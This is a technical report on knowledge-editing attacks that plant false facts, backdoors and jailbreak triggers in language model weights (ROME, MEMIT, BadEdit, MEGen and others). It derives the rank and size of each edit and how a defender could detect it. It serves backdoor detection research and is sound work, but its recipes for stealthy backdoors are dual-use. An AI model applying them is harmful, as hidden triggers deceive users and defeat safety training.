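# What knowledge-editing attacks leave in a model's weights, and how hard they are to detect

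## What is an editing attack, and which weights does it change?

Knowledge-editing methods change a specific fact or behavior of a trained language model by altering its weights directly, usually in a few matrices, instead of retraining it. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns a text into a prediction of the next word. Researchers built these methods to maintain models, for example by correcting the name of a head of state after a change of government. An editing attack uses the same methods to plant a false claim, a bias or a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the method behind much of the later work, and warned that people could use direct editing to add misinformation or bias to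 a model.

### The supply-chain case

Open models circulate as checkpoints, files that hold a model's weights, on public hubs such as Hugging Face. Anyone can download one, alter it and upload the result. The company Mithril Security demonstrated this in 2023. Huynh and Hardouin describe in *PoisonGPT* how they used ROME to edit GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it tied the phrase "first man who landed on the moon" to Yuri Gagarin. They uploaded the edited model to a repository called "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real name. The model gave the false answer about the moon landing but answered other questions normally. On ToxiGen, a toxic-language benchmark, its accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percent.

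That last figure proves less than it seems to, because a toxicity benchmark isn't designed to detect a changed fact about space history, and Huynh and Hardouin report no comparison of the two sets of weights. The upload also did little damage. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), people downloaded the model a little over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it, and Huynh thought most of them knew what they were getting. The page had warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI, but it didn't mention the planted answer. Mithril was also selling a product to certify where models come from, and Hugging Face's spokeswoman described its framing as an advertisement, while agreeing that provenance is a key issue. PoisonGPT is therefore good evidence that attackers can distribute an edited model this way, but it gives little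 indication of how often they do.

The route remains open because hubs do not check what publishers say about their models. *Position*, a paper on the safety risks of editing (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), describes a hypothetical publisher who fine-tunes a model on news articles and advertises better summaries. The summaries are better, but the checkpoint also contains a malicious edit. This edit is harder to detect than PoisonGPT's because a buyer who compares the checkpoint with its base model (the original from which it is said to derive) expects to see differences.

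Trodet (2025), in *LLM Poisoning [1/3]*, assumes an attacker who can download and modify a model's weights but lacks the resources to retrain it. This attacker wants a small change with a high attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, also assume write access to the weights before distribution. Neither paper assumes that the attacker has any control over the original training.

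Some editing methods leave the existing weights unchanged and store new knowledge in added parameters. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* that defenders can easily spot these additions. This report does not discuss such attacks further. The survey also counts fine-tuning on poisoned data as model editing, but this report uses "edit" only for a targeted change and treats fine-tuning as a comparison.

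### The MLP layer as a store of keys and values

These language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each have two main parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The feed-forward part, or MLP layer, then processes each token's vector separately. One matrix expands the vector, a nonlinear function suppresses some of the resulting numbers, and a second matrix compresses the result.

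Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed viewing a transformer's MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of its parameters, as a memory in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. In their account, each row of a layer's first matrix is a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and a matching vector in the second matrix is the value that the layer adds to its output when the pattern occurs. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and asked graduate students to inspect the texts that activated each key most. The students found at least one recognizable pattern for every key.

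ROME uses a related but different definition of keys and values, and the difference affects the trace an edit leaves. The key is the whole vector k that enters the second matrix, W, and the value is the whole output vector, Wk. A single matrix can store many such pairs approximately. In Llama-3.1-8B, according to Trodet, a key has 14,336 numbers and a value has 4,096, so W holds about 58.7 million weights, or roughly 0.7 percent of the model.

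Meng and colleagues chose this matrix based on an experiment. They gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual prompts, added noise to the subject's name so that the model tended to get the answer wrong, and then restored parts of the original computation to see which ones recovered the right answer. At the last token of the subject, restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, while restoring attention outputs there raised it by 1.6 points. They therefore edit a single middle layer (layer 18 in GPT-2 XL) and take the key from the last token of the subject's name.

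### The ROME update

Suppose that W already stores a collection of old keys, the columns of a matrix K, as well as a linear map can in the least-squares sense. An editor wants a new matrix W + Δ that returns a chosen value v for one key k and disturbs the old pairs as little as possible. Two quantities settle the answer. One is the residual, the wanted value minus the current output:

r = v − Wk

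The other is C = KKᵀ, the (uncentered) covariance of the keys up to a constant factor, which records how strongly ordinary text uses each direction in key space. Because W is already the best fit to the old pairs, the extra squared error that an edit causes on them is exactly the squared size of ΔK. The task is to minimize that quantity subject to Δk = r. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives ΔC = λkᵀ for some unknown column vector λ, and so Δ = λkᵀC⁻¹. Multiplying by k and applying the constraint gives λ = r / (kᵀC⁻¹k). The result, in the compact form used by Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, is:

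Δ = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The numerator is a column vector times a row vector, and the denominator is a single number. The column is the change the editor wants to make to the layer's output. The row determines which inputs receive that change, and it depends on the subject of the edit and on C. Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 key vectors that the model produces on Wikipedia text, so C depends on the base model and ordinary prose but not on the planted claim. Multiplying C by a constant leaves Δ unchanged because the constant cancels.

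A two-dimensional example shows the pieces. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, let the key be (3, 4) and let the wanted value be (3, 9). The current output is (3, 4), so the residual is (0, 5). The denominator is 3² + 4² = 25, and the change is:

Δ = (0, 5)ᵀ(3, 4) / 25 = the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8)

The edited matrix W + Δ has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 1.8). It sends (3, 4) to (3, 9), as the editor wanted. The output for (4, −3), a key at right angles to (3, 4), is still (4, −3). The outputs for other keys change in proportion to their overlap with (3, 4).

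The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it. Both rows of Δ are multiples of (0.6, 0.8), so its rank is one. Every ROME edit also has rank one, whatever the size of the matrix. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions, largest first. Those of Δ are 1 and 0. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, measures the overall size of the change, which here is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so for a rank-one matrix it equals the only nonzero singular value.

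For ROME in general that value is ‖r‖ ‖C⁻¹k‖ / (kᵀC⁻¹k), where the bars denote the length of a vector. When C is the identity, it reduces to ‖r‖ / ‖k‖, which is 5 / 5 = 1 in the example, and no edit that achieves the same result for the same key can be smaller. A realistic C makes the edit slightly larger. The inverse covariance protects the model's other outputs by reducing the update along directions that ordinary text uses heavily, so the update must be larger along the others. If C had 4 and 1 on its diagonal, the second row of Δ would be about (0.21, 1.10) and its norm about 1.12.

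### Many edits over several layers

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced, handles thousands together. Stack the new keys as the columns of a matrix, now called K, and their residuals as the columns of R. The update to one layer is:

Δ = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

C again summarizes the old keys, but now includes a weight that sets how much the old associations count relative to the new ones, so its scale no longer cancels. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out that the real difference between the methods is their objective. ROME requires the new pair to hold exactly, while MEMIT only minimizes the squared error over the old and new pairs together. In the two-dimensional example, MEMIT's formula divides by 26 where ROME's divides by 25, so the norm of the change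 falls to about 0.96 and the output for (3, 4) becomes roughly (3, 8.81), a little short of the target.

MEMIT also spreads its changes over several layers. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8 in ascending order. Layer 3 makes a sixth of the total change required, layer 4 makes a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 makes the rest, so the six shares are about equal. A defender inspecting the weights would therefore find six moderately altered matrices rather than a single conspicuous one.

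Sun and colleagues show that the rank of each layer's change normally equals the number of edits in the batch, so a malicious batch of ten facts leaves a change of rank ten in a matrix with thousands of dimensions. The rank cannot exceed the smaller dimension of the matrix. Meng and colleagues put 10,000 facts into GPT-J, more than the 4,096 rows of each edited matrix, and with that many edits the formula no longer guarantees a low-rank change.

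### Few matrices, few parameters, low rank

Writers on editing attacks often call the changes small, which can mean at least three things: few matrices change, few entries change, or the change has low rank. ROME changes only one matrix, but it can change every entry in it. The example above changed only two of the four entries because the first component of the residual happened to be zero. If the wanted value had been (8, 9), the residual would have been (5, 5) and both rows of the change would have been (0.6, 0.8), so all four entries would have changed, but the rank would still have been one. A change can also have full rank while altering few entries, as when 0.1 is added to each diagonal entry of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, which alters one entry in 4,096.

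Youssef and colleagues report that ROME changes up to 1 percent of a model's weights and MEMIT up to 3.4 percent, while full fine-tuning changes 100 percent. Wang and colleagues studied backdoors that a general-purpose language model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote into the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B by changing weights directly, without training and without ROME's formula. Those edits changed between 0.02 and 0.11 percent of the weights. Fine-tuning on poisoned data changed 99.84 percent, or 96.66 percent with LoRA, and every one of these backdoors fired on all the triggered test inputs. LoRA learns a low-rank change to each matrix it adapts, so its figure shows that low-rank changes can still alter nearly all of a model's weights.

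Some edits change fewer weights. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, changed about 5,600 of Phi-2's 2.78 billion parameters (about 0.0002 percent) to make the model produce a particular output when given a trigger. The edit used repeated gradient steps on selected rows, so the ROME formula does not describe its shape.

An edit that changes only a small share of a model's weights can still be easy to find when the original model is available for comparison. If a checkpoint matches its base model bit for bit everywhere except in one MLP matrix, the edit stands out because the change is so small. Youssef and colleagues argue that the small share makes an edit hard to find, but Tanveer's more cautious view, that a small modification is not necessarily indistinguishable, is more convincing, at least when such a comparison is possible. Checkpoints usually store weights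 as 16-bit numbers, so rounding can erase the smallest changes and leave a stored edit only approximately rank one.

### What the defender holds

How much of this structure anyone can see depends on what they have in hand.

A defender with a trusted copy of the original checkpoint can subtract it from the suspect one, matrix by matrix, and examine the difference. In the small example, the subtraction returns Δ exactly, with its single nonzero singular value and a row that points along the key (3, 4). When C is not the identity, multiplying a ROME difference by C removes the distortion and again leaves a row parallel to the key. Sun and colleagues developed this reasoning to show that an attacker with both checkpoints can recover private facts that an editor meant to erase, but a defender can use the same algebra to examine a suspected edit.

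Comparing a model's weights with those of its base requires an authentic copy of the right base model. A checksum, a short digest computed from a file, shows only that the file matches an expected digest. As Tanveer observes, a checksum that arrives with a malicious checkpoint is no evidence of good behavior. A checksum also helps little with an honestly fine-tuned model, because its digest will never match the base model's. The difference between that model's weights and the base's is the sum of the changes from fine-tuning and any edit.

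The defender may have **only the suspect weights**, because the original may be private, withdrawn or unidentified. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines this problem as one where the defender has the edited matrix and the rest of the model, but neither the original matrix nor any information about the edit. In the example, the defender sees the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 1.8). Its singular values are about 1.93 and 0.93, while the original's were both 1. The edited matrix has full rank, and the defender can't tell that a rank-one matrix was added without some idea of what an unedited matrix should look like.

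Customers of a hosted model usually see only its outputs, as do people who read text that someone else generated with it. They can find an edit only by asking about what was edited. Querying the example matrix with (4, −3) would never reveal the change. Real edits do slightly affect answers about related subjects. In Meng and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 XL favored the true answer over the planted one on prompts about related subjects 78.1 percent of the time before a ROME edit and 75.4 percent after it. That gap shows up over thousands of prompts but would be easy to miss in a conversation. Youssef and colleagues add that many output-based checks for bias and misinformation look for systematic patterns, which a single targeted edit may not produce. A backdoor is even harder to find, because the tester has to hit on the trigger before the model produces any abnormal output.

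## What does a BadEdit trigger leave in the edited layers?

ROME ties a new answer to one subject, whereas a backdoor has to tie an answer to a trigger that can appear in any sentence. This difference affects what the edit leaves in the weights. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) presented the first backdoor planted in a large language model by knowledge editing. The method, also called BadEdit, changes the second MLP matrix in two or three neighboring layers, using an extended version of the MEMIT formula.

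### Why a trigger needs several keys

By the middle of the model, attention has mixed information from the surrounding words into each token's key, so the nonsense word "tq" produces a different key in a film review than in a news story.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the rank-one change with rows (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) adds 5 to the second output when the key is (3, 4). If the same trigger in another sentence produces the key (5, 0), which has the same length but a different direction, the change adds only 3, which may not be enough to flip the model's answer.

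Li and colleagues therefore use many keys for one trigger. They take 15 examples of the target task, insert the trigger at a random position in each and replace the right answer with the attacker's. They get one key and one value from each triggered example. They read the key at the trigger token and average it over several versions of the text with different openings. The value is the output vector that makes the attacker's answer most likely.

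In the small example, MEMIT's formula can take both keys, (3, 4) and (5, 0), with a residual of (0, 5) for each. The second row of the change becomes about (0.98, 0.49), which adds 4.88 in either context. But it also adds 2.44 for the key (4, −3), which the first edit did not affect. Real key spaces have thousands of dimensions and far more room to keep inputs apart, but a change that responds to the trigger in many contexts may still respond to those contexts when the trigger is absent.

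### A backdoor term and a clean-task term

To limit that damage, BadEdit adds a second edit, based on clean examples of the same task. The change to each matrix is:

Δ = R_b K_bᵀ (C + K_b K_bᵀ)⁻¹ + R_c K_cᵀ (C + K_c K_cᵀ)⁻¹

The first term plants the backdoor. K_b holds the trigger keys as columns, and R_b holds their residuals. In the second term, K_c and R_c hold the keys and residuals for the clean examples, whose values make the right answers most likely. The clean keys come from the last token of the subject, or from the last token of the text when the task is to classify a review or a headline.

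C is again the covariance of the keys that ordinary text produces. Li and colleagues reused the statistics that Meng and colleagues had computed, so people other than the attacker can also get C for those models. As in MEMIT, the edited layers share the total change about equally.

The clean term pushes the model toward the right answers on the clean examples rather than just holding its outputs still, so part of the weight difference a defender would find comes from ordinary reviews or headlines and is unrelated to the trigger. BadEdit also solves for the two terms separately and adds the results. This is easier to calculate than a joint least-squares solution, which would put both sets of keys inside a single inverse, but it lets each term slightly disturb the other's outputs.

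### At most 30 directions

Li and colleagues report no singular values for the change, either in the main text or in the appendices, but a short derivation from the formula gives an upper bound on its rank.

A product of matrices cannot have a higher rank than any of its factors. With 15 triggered examples and one key each, K_bᵀ has 15 rows, so the backdoor term has rank at most 15. The clean term also has rank at most 15 when it uses 15 examples. The rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so the total change to an edited matrix has rank at most 30.

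Batching does not raise this limit on the rank. Li and colleagues divide the examples into five batches of six, apply one batch, and compute the next batch's keys and residuals from the already edited model. Each batch adds a change of rank at most six, so the total change still has rank at most 30. Any other division of the 30 examples gives the same limit. For the film-review task SST-2, the limit is 20 because Li and colleagues used only five clean examples. All the clean examples had the label "Positive", and more of them could have biased the model toward that answer.

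The figure of 30 is specific to this recipe. When clean and triggered examples come in pairs, each additional pair raises the ceiling by two. In one test on GPT2-XL, ten examples were enough for SST-2, while a fact-checking task needed about five more. Larger models needed more data to reach the same success rate.

The change may be simpler in practice than the ceiling suggests. In the two-key example above, the change still has rank one because both residuals point the same way. The 15 triggered examples in a real attack all lead to one answer, such as "Negative", so their residuals probably have a large component in common, as do their keys. The change should then have a few large singular values followed by many smaller ones, though this is a prediction from the formula and a measured spectrum could prove it wrong. Sun and colleagues' result that the rank equals the number of edits can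 hold only when the residuals are independent of one another, and even then it doesn't determine how large each singular value is.

The row directions carry more specific information. An algebraic identity turns the backdoor term into:

R_b (I + K_bᵀ C⁻¹ K_b)⁻¹ K_bᵀ C⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix. As with ROME, multiplying by C removes the distortion, and the remaining rows are combinations of the trigger keys. The same step works for the clean term and for each batch. A defender who has the weight difference and a good estimate of C can therefore recover a space of at most 30 dimensions that contains the directions the edit responds to. The trigger keys and clean keys are mixed in that space, so the calculation doesn't immediately give the trigger. The calculation also assumes that the edit is the only difference between the two checkpoints.

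### Three dense matrices

The size of the change follows from the model's dimensions. In GPT2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, the edited matrix has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns:

1,600 × 6,400 × 3 layers = 30.72 million weights

This matches the 31 million that Li and colleagues report and is about 2 percent of the model. GPT-J's matrices have 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, so three of them hold 201 million weights, about 3.4 percent of the model's 6 billion parameters. Li and colleagues report 200 million for GPT-J.

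These figures count the weights that an edit can change, but far fewer numbers are enough to describe the change itself. A rank-30 change to one GPT2-XL matrix is the sum of 30 products, each of a column with 1,600 entries and a row with 6,400. That is 240,000 numbers, about 2.3 percent of the 10.24 million entries in the matrix. At least 1,570 of the 1,600 singular values of the difference between the edited and original matrices are zero before rounding.

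The change is nevertheless dense, as in a ROME edit, so nearly every weight in the three matrices should move at least slightly. Searching for a handful of altered weights would therefore target the wrong pattern.

### What the 2024 experiments found

Li and colleagues first tested BadEdit on two models that were already old in 2024, editing layers 15 to 17 of GPT2-XL and layers 5 to 7 of GPT-J. The default trigger was "tq", and they tested it on four tasks. It was meant to produce the answer "Negative" on SST-2 and "Sports" on AGNews, a set of news stories with four topics. On factual prompts about people's mother tongues it was meant to produce "Hungarian", and on questions asking for an opinion, a negative one.

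Without any worked examples in the prompt, BadEdit's attack success rate was between 96.4 and 100 percent on all four tasks in both models. The results below, in percentages, compare it with BadNet, the conventional approach of fine-tuning the whole model on poisoned examples. In these results, both methods used the same 15 examples.

| Model and measure | Original model | BadEdit | BadNet |
|---|---|---|---|
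| GPT2-XL, attack success on SST-2 | 0.00 | 100.0 | 73.65 |
| GPT2-XL, clean accuracy on SST-2 | 57.80 | 57.80 | 50.92 |
| GPT2-XL, the same with worked examples in the prompt | 86.12 | 86.08 | 52.64 |
| GPT2-XL, exact match on CoQA | 44.50 | 44.30 | 33.40 |
| GPT-J, attack success on SST-2 | 0.00 | 100.0 | 95.02 |
| GPT-J, clean accuracy on SST-2 | 64.22 | 64.33 | 59.63 |
| GPT-J, the same with worked examples in the prompt | 92.66 | 92.55 | 49.08 |
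| GPT-J, exact match on CoQA | 55.60 | 55.50 | 37.50 |

CoQA is a conversational question-answering test unrelated to the backdoor, and exact match is the share of answers that agree word for word with a reference answer. The CoQA result is better evidence that the edit's side effects are small than the first accuracy figure for GPT2-XL. That figure, 57.80 percent on a test with two possible answers, is not much better than guessing, so the model had little ability for the edit to damage. The accuracy figures measured with worked examples in the prompt start higher and also barely change.

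BadNet is a weak baseline when it has to adjust every weight using 15 examples. Given all 67,349 training examples, it reached 99.29 percent attack success on GPT2-XL, but exact match on CoQA fell further, to 31.60 percent. It also took more than two hours, compared with two minutes for BadEdit. These results support the claim that BadEdit does much less collateral damage than full fine-tuning on poisoned data, though they don't show that every form of fine-tuning does as much damage.

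Ordinary benchmarks are poor at detecting a BadEdit trigger. A drop of 0.2 points on CoQA would not make anyone suspicious, and a buyer would need the original model's score to notice it.

BadEdit seems to tie the trigger closely to a particular output word and only loosely to the idea of a bad review. When Li and colleagues rephrased the SST-2 prompt, attack success in GPT2-XL fell only from 100 to 93.13 percent. When they kept the prompt but replaced the answer word "Negative" with "Bad", it fell to 61.49 percent in GPT2-XL and 58.33 percent in GPT-J. If the trigger is tied to the word, the column directions of the weight difference should favor that word after passing through the later layers.

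Li and colleagues also tried common words, short phrases, and a long word that the model splits into seven tokens as triggers. With the standard five batches, the lowest success rate on SST-2 was 87.28 percent, for "Love", so a defender cannot limit a search to rare strings. The rank ceiling is the same for all these triggers because each example still supplies one key.

### Where in the model to look

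BadEdit edits layers 15 to 17 by default, a choice based on Meng and colleagues' experiments with factual recall, but the attack also works in other layers. Li and colleagues tried the edit at different depths in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, and measured its success on SST-2. The attack was notably weaker in the first ten layers and the last five. Its success rate was close to 100 percent from layer 15 to layer 35, and accuracy on reviews without the trigger changed little wherever they put the edit.

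BadEdit concludes that the freedom to choose which layers to edit makes the attack stealthier. That is true against a defender who inspects only the default layers. But a defender with the original checkpoint can easily subtract all 48 of its matrices from those in the suspect model, and the edits will show up as clear differences whichever layers they are in.

The freedom matters more when the original is missing and the defender has to judge each matrix by its own statistics. Suppose a test wrongly flags 1 percent of clean matrices. It would flag about 3 percent of clean models if the defender applied it to three layers, and about 38 percent if the defender applied it to all 48, assuming its errors are independent. To lower that rate, the defender would have to require stronger evidence before flagging a matrix, and would then miss more real edits.

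Even a complete check of the MLP layers would miss attacks that change only other weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) contrasts BadEdit's layer results with TrojFM, which trains only the input vectors of the trigger's tokens. These make up about 0.00002 percent of Llama-3-8B's parameters, yet the attack succeeds 93.5 to 98.3 percent of the time.

### Defenses without a weight comparison

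Li and colleagues discuss two kinds of defense, fine-tuning the suspect model on clean data and searching the training data for poisoned examples. In their tests, the backdoor largely survived fine-tuning. They rightly rule out searching the training data because a BadEdit attacker does not need to poison a public dataset. The attacker keeps the few examples used for the edit, and the victim receives only the weights.

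The BadEdit paper does not compare the edited weights with the original ones. This is a significant omission given its own threat model, in which the attacker starts from a clean public model that a defender who recognizes it can usually download too. The evidence that BadEdit is stealthy comes from the edited model's outputs, so it is of little use in judging whether a defender could detect the attack by subtracting one checkpoint from the other.

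Later benchmarks have not filled this gap. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) evaluated seven defenses, but only against poisoned training data, because they found no public implementations of defenses against weight editing. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three defenses against BadEdit, with mixed results. All three try to harden a model before an attack, and none examines the weights afterward. With one of them, Vaccine, attack success on SST-2 rose from 20.7 to 40.0 percent in the smallest model.

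### Does BadEdit work on newer models?

In an appendix, Li and colleagues extend their results beyond GPT2-XL and GPT-J to Falcon-7B and two Llama 2 models. They report success rates of 91.59 to 100 percent after editing only two layers in each model, but other teams have had much less success.

*BackdoorLLM* reproduced the attack on a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, where the trigger produced the target label on 99.54 percent of SST-2 inputs, compared with 88.57 percent for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 60.69 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The Llama 3 figure overstates the trigger's effect, because the edited model already gave the target label on 48.07 percent of inputs without the trigger, as one might expect on a test with two labels. The trigger therefore added less than 13 points. On a task where the trigger was meant to change the sentiment of generated text, it made no useful difference to Llama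 2. The success rate was 45.47 percent without the trigger and 40.52 percent with it.

Li, Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to model size, arguing that redundant parameters make it harder to find the right place to edit. Size alone doesn't explain this convincingly, because the original paper's appendix reports 98.69 percent on SST-2 for Llama-2-13B. The weaker results come from chat and instruction-tuned models, which may respond differently. The two papers also measure success differently. An unedited GPT2-XL scores zero on the original paper's SST-2 measure, but a simple count of target labels would give it a substantial score.

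Li, Liu and colleagues found an even weaker attack in 2026. They edited two layers in each of three models and counted only inputs that the model had classified correctly without the trigger:

| Model | Edited layers | Attack success, SST-2 | Attack success, AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4–5 | 20.7% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6–7 | 1.7% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14–15 | 10.9% | 0% |

The models they tested don't fit their suggestion that current models are deeper and that later layers therefore dilute a local edit. GPT2-XL, where the attack worked almost perfectly, has 48 layers, while Llama-3.2-1B has 16 and Qwen3-4B has 36. The edited Llama models were also poor classifiers. The 3B model got 49.9 percent of clean SST-2 reviews right, no better than chance, and the 1B model got 28.7 percent on AGNews, where guessing among four topics would give 25 percent. The success rates for these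 models are unreliable because there were so few correct answers to flip. The Qwen model is a better test because it classified 81.9 percent of clean SST-2 reviews correctly, and the attack mostly failed there too.

BadEdit does better on a different task, making safety-trained models comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. *DualEdit* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline for this task. Across Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and three sets of prompts, it succeeded on 45.56 to 67.28 percent of requests with the trigger and 6.08 to 23.81 percent without it. The edited models sometimes began by agreeing and then refused.

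These results show that BadEdit is an unreliable attack on recent models, at least with its published settings, but that does not make its trace any fainter. The number of keys limits the rank of the change, and the formula changes the matrices whether or not the model's answer flips. A defender with the original weights could therefore find an edit whose backdoor never worked, even though testing the model's outputs with the right trigger might reveal nothing wrong.

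## Do later editing backdoors leave the same trace?

BadEdit's experiments covered short labels, facts and the tone of an opinion, and its triggers were fixed strings. In 2026 Li, Liu and colleagues still considered it an open question whether the method would extend to more complex generated text and other kinds of trigger, but other teams had already built editing backdoors of both kinds. Concept-ROT is triggered by a subject instead of a word, and MEGen makes the model write free-form text. Both still change the second matrix of MLP layers, and neither formula allows a weight change of higher rank than BadEdit's. Both teams evaluated their attacks by the models' output and published no measurements of the weight difference, so the formulas are the main evidence about the trace.

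### A key that stands for a concept

In *Concept-ROT*, Grimes, Christiani and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that activate when a text is about a subject such as computer science or ancient civilizations, without requiring any particular word. The edit uses the ROME formula and changes one matrix in one layer.

This is possible because a key is a vector of activations, and texts on the same subject tend to produce activations with a large component in common. Grimes and colleagues reduce the activations from a set of such texts to a single vector k, using either the mean or the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. The mean keeps what the texts share and cancels much of what is peculiar to each one. In the ROME formula, k then replaces the key for a person's or city's name.

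For any other key q, the edit adds the residual r multiplied by a score:

s(q) = kᵀC⁻¹q / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The score is 1 for the concept key and close to 0 for most unrelated keys, but it can also fall in between, so the edited matrix doesn't sharply separate texts about the concept from other texts. A text that mentions the concept in passing might receive half of the shift, and the later layers determine whether that is enough to change the model's behavior.

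The change has rank one however many texts are averaged into the key, because it is still one column times one row. The two trigger keys from the earlier example, (3, 4) and (5, 0), have the mean (4, 2). With C equal to the identity and a residual of (0, 5), the second row of the change is 5 × (4, 2) / 20 = (1, 0.5), which adds exactly 5 for both of the original keys. MEMIT's formula gave almost the same row, (0.98, 0.49), when the two keys were kept separate. If the keys had different residuals, the two methods' changes would differ more, and keeping the keys separate could produce a change of rank two.

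Averaging makes the change slightly larger. The mean key (4, 2) has a length of about 4.47, while each of the two keys has a length of 5, so the norm of the change is 1.12 instead of the 1.00 that a single key of length 5 would need. By the same reasoning, a broad concept with very varied texts should have a shorter mean key and need a larger change to get the same residual. This reasoning doesn't carry over directly to the principal component, which has no natural length.

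A defender who subtracts the base model's weights from those of a Concept-ROT model should see one altered matrix whose difference has a single nonzero singular value, as with an ordinary ROME edit. Multiplying the difference's row by C gives the direction of the concept key, which is harder to interpret than the key of a single word. To interpret it, the defender could run many ordinary texts through the base model, rank them by the score above, and look for a subject that the highest-scoring texts share. *Concept-ROT* describes its edit as a rank-one update but reports no singular values or norms. Grimes and colleagues suspect that analyzing the weights could detect the edit, but they did not test this.

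### What free-form output changes

In *MEGen*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat for tasks that include summarizing news and finding names in a text. In the final version, published in 2025, they argue that people underestimated the risk because most earlier backdoors only flipped yes-or-no answers.

BadEdit's target for a film review was the word "Negative". MEGen's target was the start of a sentence, "Let's talk about terrorist", which the model continued. When the trigger was present, the edited models could still do their assigned task while adding inflammatory claims. Some outputs contained the full target phrase, some used only part of its structure, and in others the model dropped the phrase and wrote freely about terrorist attacks.

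An edit can produce a longer output without being larger. As in the other methods, an optimizer looks for one output vector at the trigger's position, here the one that makes the whole target phrase most likely. This vector influences later tokens through attention, and the model's unedited weights produce the rest of the text. The free-form target therefore changes the residual, and with it the column direction of the weight difference, but it needs no extra keys or matrices. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *Lazare, veni foras* that the attacker loses exact control over individual tokens as the target gets longer. A defender who translated the column direction back into words would thus probably find the opening phrase or its theme, not the full text that a user would see.

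Qiu and colleagues apply MEMIT's batch formula to layers 4 to 8, with 5 to 30 examples at a time. The rank of each change can't exceed the number of examples, which gives a ceiling of 30 for the largest batch. The way they build the examples implies a much lower figure. Every example in a batch begins with the same words, such as "each individual", where "individual" is the trigger and "each" is the word before it in the instruction. The film review or news story comes afterward. Llama processes text from left to right, so nothing after the trigger can affect the trigger's key, and all n examples share one key k. Their residuals may differ, but only the average r̄ matters, and the formula simplifies to:

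Δ = n r̄ kᵀC⁻¹ / (1 + n kᵀC⁻¹k)

The update is again one column times one row, so each of the five matrices should change by a rank-one matrix. MEGen averages the key over several randomly generated openings, and the derivation assumes that every example uses the same set. If the sets differed, the keys would differ slightly, and each change would have a few small singular values in addition to the large one.

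The formula also predicts that adding examples should hardly change the size of the edit. In the two-dimensional example, with k = (3, 4) and an average residual of (0, 5), the norm is 0.96 for one example, 0.99 for five and almost 1.00 for 30. Some of the published results fit this prediction. On SST-2, attack success without worked examples in the prompt was at least 99.88 percent for every batch size, and clean accuracy was 90.13 percent for batches of 10, 15, 20 and 30. But on CounterFact, a set of factual statements, success fell from 93.99 percent with 20 examples to 62.76 percent with 30. The added examples may have shifted the average residual in a less useful direction, but Qiu and colleagues don't report the residuals.

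In Llama-2-7B, each edited matrix has 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns, so five of them hold about 225 million weights, or 3.3 percent of the model. If the change to each matrix has rank one, 15,104 numbers can describe that change. The MEGen edit would then change more matrices than BadEdit does but leave a simpler pattern in each.

Qiu and colleagues base MEGen's claims of stealth on text. They measured how natural a sentence looked with the trigger in it, and how often the planted content appeared without the trigger, which was at most 1.4 percent of the time on Llama 2. They also tested 100 rewordings of the instruction for each of two tasks, each with its own trigger, and success averaged 99.23 percent on SST-2 and 94.52 percent on AGNews. The triggers included words as common as "also", "on" and "then", so a defender can't expect the recovered key to belong to an odd string. A low rank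 doesn't guarantee mild side effects either. In Baichuan2-7B-Chat, a five-example edit reduced accuracy on clean film reviews from 89.90 to 70.75 percent.

### The footprints compared

Three other methods target the safety training of chat models. *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes* (2025) presents JailbreakEdit, which changes MLP weights with an adapted version of ROME's constrained least-squares edit. DualEdit, by Jiang and colleagues, changes the second MLP matrix under the same least-squares condition as ROME. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (Yin, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEdit, which also changes the second MLP matrix but confines the change to the null space of ordinary keys, the directions those keys don't use.

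Zeng and colleagues attribute null-space constraints to all three methods, but DualEdit's published equations contain only the least-squares condition.

| Method | Matrices changed | Trigger | Rank of each change under the update rule | Weight measurements in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
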